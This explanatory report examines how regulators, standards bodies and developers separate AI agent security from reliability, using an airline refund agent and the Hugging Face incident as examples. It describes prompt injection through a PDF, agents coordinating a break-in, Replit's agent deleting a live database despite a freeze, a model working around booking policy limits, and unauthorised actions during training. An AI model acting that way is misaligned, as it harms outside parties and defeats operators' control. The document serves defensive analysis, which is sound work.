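The US government first treated such behaviour as a security problem. CAISI's January 2026 request for information lists hostile data and planted backdoors as the first two risks, and the third is that an uncompromised model may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its example is *specification gaming*, in which a model meets the literal terms of its goal in a way its designers did not want. The Hugging Face incident six months later fits this description closely.

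Including uncompromised models under "security" is useful because a security team that limits an agent's access then has to consider what the model might do by itself as well as what an attacker might make it do. The drawback is that "security" no longer implies an attacker, while most security tests still assume one. An agent could resist every injection in a test and still break into another company's systems when it meets an impossible task. A developer who reported only the agent's attack success rate would miss this risk.

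Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, want this category to cover plain unreliability as well. They argue that a model can be a threat without being misaligned, because it may behave differently each time it runs. Their example is an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. They call this inconsistent enforcement of policy a security vulnerability and a source of legal liability. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case about a chatbot, as establishing that organisations are responsible for what their agents tell people.

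The refund example is convincing because a customer can exploit the inconsistency by asking again. The argument is weaker for failures that nobody would want to cause. Rabanser and colleagues also list agents that can't predict when they are likely to fail. This is a serious defect, but it does not by itself let anyone attack the agent.

It is also hard to see where their extension would stop. Integrity includes the accuracy of records, so an agent that refunds the wrong flight because it misread a date has damaged the integrity of the booking system. On this reading, nearly every mistake that changes a record is a security failure, and calling it one no longer helps the airline decide whether to test the agent by rerunning ordinary tasks or by hiring people to attack it.

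Rabanser and colleagues have a reasonable motive for the extension. They expected most other replies to focus on attacks and backdoors, and wanted CAISI to include reliability tests in its guidelines. They point out that aviation and nuclear engineers already treat internal failures as a primary concern. But CAISI could recommend both kinds of test without calling them both security. Qi and colleagues warn that people who merge the two goals tend to neglect one. In security guidelines, the neglected goal would probably be reliability.

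They also warned in their reply that when agents use each other's outputs, one agent's mistake can become a premise that others accept. The Hugging Face incident later illustrated this. The agent that took a stranger's "GO" for authorisation did something similar.

Rabanser and colleagues also want incident reports to include which dimension of reliability failed, such as consistency or predictability. The Hugging Face attack would presumably count as a failure of safety in their narrow sense. That classification is correct, but it would put a coordinated break-in in the same category as a wrong refund.

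### What the October definition gains and loses

The January request grouped uninstructed actions with injections and backdoors. The October practices still treat injections and backdoors as attacks but class uninstructed actions as control incidents. This helps investigators, who need to look for different things in each case. After an injection, the airline needs to find the hostile text, block its sender and look for similar emails. After an uninstructed action, the operator needs to examine the task, the training and other agents based on the same model. The practices also include two steps that would do little against an attacker. According to National Law Review, they tell operators to pause similar agents and, if the incident happened during training, to recover in a way that doesn't reinforce the behaviour.

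The definition works less well when the source of an instruction is hard to classify. The agent that paused until it saw "GO" received its direction from another agent, which was neither its operator nor obviously an adversary. If the directing agent counts as an adversary, the paused agent's attack was "instructed" and only the directing agent's behaviour belongs in a control incident; otherwise, both agents' behaviour does. The distinction hardly matters for the Hugging Face incident as a whole, since hundreds of agents took part and no person directed them. It would matter in a smaller case where one hijacked agent passed instructions to several others.

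The lower boundary is also vague. Only the word "significant" separates a control incident from an ordinary error that breaks a rule, and the agencies leave a scale of severity to future work. Replit's agent broke an explicit freeze and deleted a live database with no attacker involved. The incident seems to meet the definition, although nothing suggests that the agent looked for a way around a control. A large enough mistaken refund might also count, since the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. The category therefore mixes agents that fail to follow a limit with agents that work around it, and only the second group clearly needs separate treatment.

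The cause may also be unknown when the response has to begin. Hugging Face knew within days that an AI agent had attacked it, but it couldn't tell whether a criminal had directed the agent. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. A victim doesn't have the agent's logs, so it can't search them for an injected instruction as the operator can.

### The people outside

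The opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) objects that the October practices leave victims exposed. Ariel Parnes co-founded Mitiga, a security company, and so has a commercial interest in organisations that need help after an attack. The objection still has some force. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for operators, and they define a control incident by the rules of the agent's operator, not by whether it harmed anyone else.

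The practices partly address this. Under them, operators should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding there. Operators should also provide a channel for outsiders to report incidents. However, an operator can notify victims only after it has noticed the incident. Hugging Face had detected, contained and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. A victim in Hugging Face's position has to treat the event as an ordinary intrusion. The separate category helps it only later, when it wants to know what the agents were looking for and whether anyone is likely to misuse what they took.

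Khlaaf objects to definitions that depend on what the operator wants. She argues that in safety engineering, a system that does exactly what its owner intended can still be unsafe, because the owner's intention may harm others. Suppose the airline tells its agent to reject valid claims from customers who seem unlikely to complain, and the agent does so every time. The agent is consistent, no outsider has subverted it, and it has broken none of its operator's rules, so this is not a control incident. The case doesn't fit Lin and colleagues' definitions either, because the harm is intended but nobody is attacking the system. It is a failure under only one of the three tests, the direction test.

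## How standards, laws and developers separate the two

Carmakers already work under separate standards for accidents and attacks. They also divide accidents according to whether anything in the car has malfunctioned.

### Three standards for one car

ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers hazards in cars from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, whether the cause is a random chip failure or a software bug. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when everything in the car works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), which ISO wrote with the engineering society SAE International, covers attacks. All three kinds of hazard have rough counterparts in the airline's agent.

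| Standard | Example in a car | Closest failure of the airline's agent |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A brake sensor stops sending data | The payment tool times out |
| ISO 21448 | A working camera takes a white lorry for bright sky | The agent reads 03/04 as 4 March |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | An attacker sends a false brake command over the car's internal network | A PDF tells the agent to pay a new card |

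Most ordinary mistakes by agents happen without any part breaking. When a model misreads a date, for example, engineers have nothing to repair and must instead find the situations the design handles badly. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Testing should uncover the unknown hazardous ones so that engineers can change the design to handle them.

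The standards also measure risk differently. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate how badly a malfunction could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how easily the driver could stay in control. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D. At level D, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate the damage an attack would do and how feasible it is, for example by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. ISO/SAE 21434 has no equivalent target for failure rates.

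Intent matters in ISO 21448 even when there is no attacker. The standard covers misuse that a carmaker can reasonably foresee, such as a driver trusting lane-keeping too much and looking at her phone, but it excludes deliberate abuse. Hanging a weight on the steering wheel to defeat the hands-on check probably counts as deliberate abuse.

ISO/SAE 21434 borrows its scale for injury severity from ISO 26262. Because one component can fall under all three standards, ISO 26262 requires carmakers to set up communication between their safety and cybersecurity teams. Suppose the security team adds an authentication code to every brake command, and the brakes reject any command without a valid code. If a memory fault corrupts the key used for these codes, the brakes will reject the driver's genuine commands. Each team might approve its part of this design without noticing the problem.

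None of the three standards clearly covers a component that works around its limits to reach a goal, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers errors and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may arise in the system or its surroundings, particularly from its interaction with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 requires these systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance.

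Paragraphs 4 and 5 also suggest different remedies. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, under paragraph 4. Under the same paragraph, developers of systems that keep learning must limit the risk of biased outputs influencing later operations. The full text of paragraph 5, reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, calls for measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It does not mention redundancy. This omission makes sense because running a manipulated agent three times can make an attack more likely to succeed.

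Paragraph 5 does not mention prompt injection. An injected instruction probably counts as an input designed to cause a mistake, and the general duty at the start of the paragraph seems to cover it anyway. A thief may email the airline but has no permission to change its refund rules, so the thief is presumably "unauthorised". The list also includes "model flaws", which can do harm without an attacker, so the paragraph does not completely separate security from reliability.

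Paragraph 4 would cover the case in which the airline's agent mistook the travel agent's note for an instruction, because nobody was trying to exploit anything. It would apparently also cover an agent that breaks its operator's rules on its own initiative, since no third party is involved. But backup plans and redundancy do little about an agent that looks for ways around its limits. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Article 15 provisions and in the corresponding ones for general-purpose models in Article 55.

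Neither paragraph applies yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Article 15. There are now two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples, and National Law Review adds credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.
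- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery.

The airline's refund agent would probably not be covered, because handling refunds is not among the listed uses. An agent that screened job applicants for the airline would be covered from December 2027.

### NIST's plan for incident guidance

NIST divides AI incidents by the role the AI system plays. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, proposed two categories. In a *cybersecurity incident*, someone compromises the AI system, for example through prompt injection, stolen models or poisoned data. In an *AI-induced incident*, the use or failure of an AI system causes harm without such a compromise.

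In Internal Report 8621, its account of the workshop, NIST turns this into a plan for revising Special Publication 800-61, its main guidance on responding to incidents. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The plan, which sets no deadlines, also provides for a separate document on highly capable agents that act outside their intended task during training and evaluation, which matches the October practices on control incidents.

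Part B would not be a guide to reliability, because Raunak and Cihon's examples of AI-induced incidents include deliberate misuse as well as hallucinations. In one example a criminal gets a model's help with a bioweapon, and in another a state uses AI accounts to run cyberattacks. The AI system is the tool in these incidents, not the target. A team responding to them would need to find the user, instead of the fault it would look for after a misread date.

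The airline may also wait a long time for guidance on Monday's misread date, because Part B is only a possibility and Raunak and Cihon planned to focus it on national security and public safety. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, states that the existing publication is for cybersecurity incidents. Earlier US guidance left the same gap. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) excluded risks to life, health, property and the environment from its playbook on AI cybersecurity, and told organisations to handle them through their own procedures.

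The treatment of specification gaming shows how unsettled the categories are. CAISI's January request for information called it a security risk. In May, Raunak and Cihon listed it as a malfunction, although Cihon was the official contact for that request. The October practices added control incidents as a further category. The documents have different purposes, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but an operator could not use them as a single classification.

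CAISI also limited its January request on agent security to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. It mentioned reliability only as something that security problems may undermine.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) is NIST's summary of the replies. Its published abstract reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats slow adoption, and that established cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting. The abstract takes no position on where security ends and reliability begins, so the summary does not appear to have settled whether ordinary unreliability belongs in agent security, as Rabanser and colleagues had argued.

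### Where developers report each problem

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 separated the two fairly clearly. It reported prompt injection results in a chapter on agentic safety, alongside tests of whether the model helps malicious users. A separate chapter, the alignment assessment, covered deception and other misaligned behaviour by the model itself. OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 grouped prompt injection, hallucinations and deception together as baseline safety evaluations.

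Google's Frontier Safety Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, covered misalignment, while its security staff wrote about prompt injection in other documents. *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025), by Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive, treats "rogue actions" as one of two main security risks. The term includes actions an attacker causes as well as actions that result from a simple misunderstanding, such as emailing the wrong Mike.

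The Frontier Model Forum used the same term in its reply to CAISI. It listed rogue action as a security concern and named prompt injection as a core cause. Although it grouped injection resistance and reliability under security, it asked CAISI to develop repeatable ways to measure each.

An example from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 shows why an agent's conduct should be reported separately. In an airline test from a later version of τ-bench, a customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline's policy forbids this, so the expected answer is a refusal. The model noticed that the policy allowed cabin upgrades and let passengers in the higher cabin change their flights, so it proposed upgrading the customer and then changing the flight. The benchmark counted this as a failure. Anthropic called the solution legitimate but acknowledged that finding ways around intended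 limits could be undesirable in other settings. An accuracy score would count this the same as a misread date, and an injection test wouldn't detect it.

Since July 2026, incident disclosures have also provided information on conduct. By Parnes's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October. Parnes estimates that the true number is over 80. About half reached an outside party. Anthropic mainly blamed its test software and operations. It had told the models that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a partner left the test machines connected to the internet. Developers can be slow to notice such incidents. Parnes reports that a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

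A developer could also base its decision to release a model on the model's conduct. If internal tests show that a new model does not reliably stay within its authorised scope, better scores on prompt-injection tests would not resolve that concern. The developer would need a separate release threshold for conduct.

### Release requirements for the airline's agent

The airline can follow the carmakers and give reliability and security separate requirements, tests, thresholds and teams. It should add a third set for agents that work around their limits, since neither ordinary requests nor simulated attacks test for that behavior well.

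| | Reliability | Security | Staying within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Handle at least 97% of honest requests correctly | Let fewer than 5% of attack campaigns obtain money or another passenger's data | Stop and report when a task is impossible |
| Test | 1,000 past emails with known correct outcomes | 59 campaigns by skilled testers, each with up to 300 emails | 100 impossible tasks, such as a refund that the payment tool always rejects |
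| Release threshold | No more than 20 wrong outcomes | No successful campaign | No attempt to get around a control |
| Responsible team | Refunds | Security | Refunds and security jointly |

The thresholds are stricter than the requirements because an agent can pass a test by luck. If the 1,000 emails are a random sample of ordinary mail, 20 or fewer errors make the airline at least 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3%. For security, if 5% of campaigns could defeat an agent, it would survive 59 independent campaigns only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). That result applies only to attackers no better than the testers.

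The last test is the weakest. An agent that evades a control in 3% of impossible tasks would still get through 100 such tasks without doing so about one time in 20. Even a much lower rate could matter for an agent that handles 10,000 emails a day. The airline should therefore keep the payment limits in separate software even if the agent passes.

Either team should be able to block a release, and both should repeat their tests after a change. If the security team installs a new injection detector, the refunds team has to check how many legitimate emails it blocks. If the refunds team makes the agent retry failed tasks, the security team has to check whether this gives attackers more attempts.

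### After a wrong refund

When the airline discovers a wrong refund, it should limit further losses before it knows the cause. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. Its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) therefore recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. The airline's plan might stop all refunds to new cards and require staff to approve any other refund the agent proposes.

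If the agent may be under an attacker's control, the airline should also revoke the agent's credentials. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can act through many connected services. Staff should save the email, its attachments, the prompt, the tool calls and the model version before anyone changes the system. Some of these records may belong to the model's supplier, so the airline needs a contract that gives it access.

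Five questions should then help separate an error from an attack:

1. Where did the money go? A refund to the card that paid for the ticket suggests an error. The airline should treat a refund to a new card as a possible attack until it has evidence otherwise.
2. What did the agent read before it paid? Staff should look for instructions in the email, the attachments and the booking's comment field.
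3. Does the failure happen again without the suspicious text? The airline can rerun the case on a copy of the agent that has no access to real payments, both with the text and without it.
4. Which other refunds look similar? A shared date format suggests an error, while a shared card, sender or phrase suggests an attack.
5. Did the agent get around a limit that nobody had told it to break? If so, the airline should also examine the task and warn the model's developer.

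The rerun may be inconclusive. ExecutiveGov notes that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. If a failure happens in one run in ten, a single rerun usually won't reproduce it, but 20 reruns have an 88% chance of reproducing it at least once.

To answer these questions, Parnes recommends relying on logs from the systems the agent acted on and treating the agent's own explanation only as a claim. At the airline, the logs would come from the booking and payment systems.

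On Monday, the money went back to the original card, the email contained no instructions, and the agent repeats the mistake when rerun with other dates in the same format. The refunds team should correct the date handling and check other flights with ambiguous dates. On Tuesday, the money went to a new card, and the agent stops making the payment once staff remove the line from the PDF. The security team should try to recover the money, search other emails for the same text, and find out whether the agent's replies also disclosed passenger data.

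The answers will often be less clear, for example when a customer's story might be true or fraudulent. A City of San José template for public agencies advises staff who are unsure to contact the head of AI incident response, the head of information security and the legal department. The airline could similarly involve both teams until the evidence rules one out.

The airline should also investigate some refunds that never went through. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not. If the payment software blocks a $30,000 refund, the airline loses no money but still needs to know whether the agent misplaced a decimal point, followed a thief's instructions or was testing the limit.
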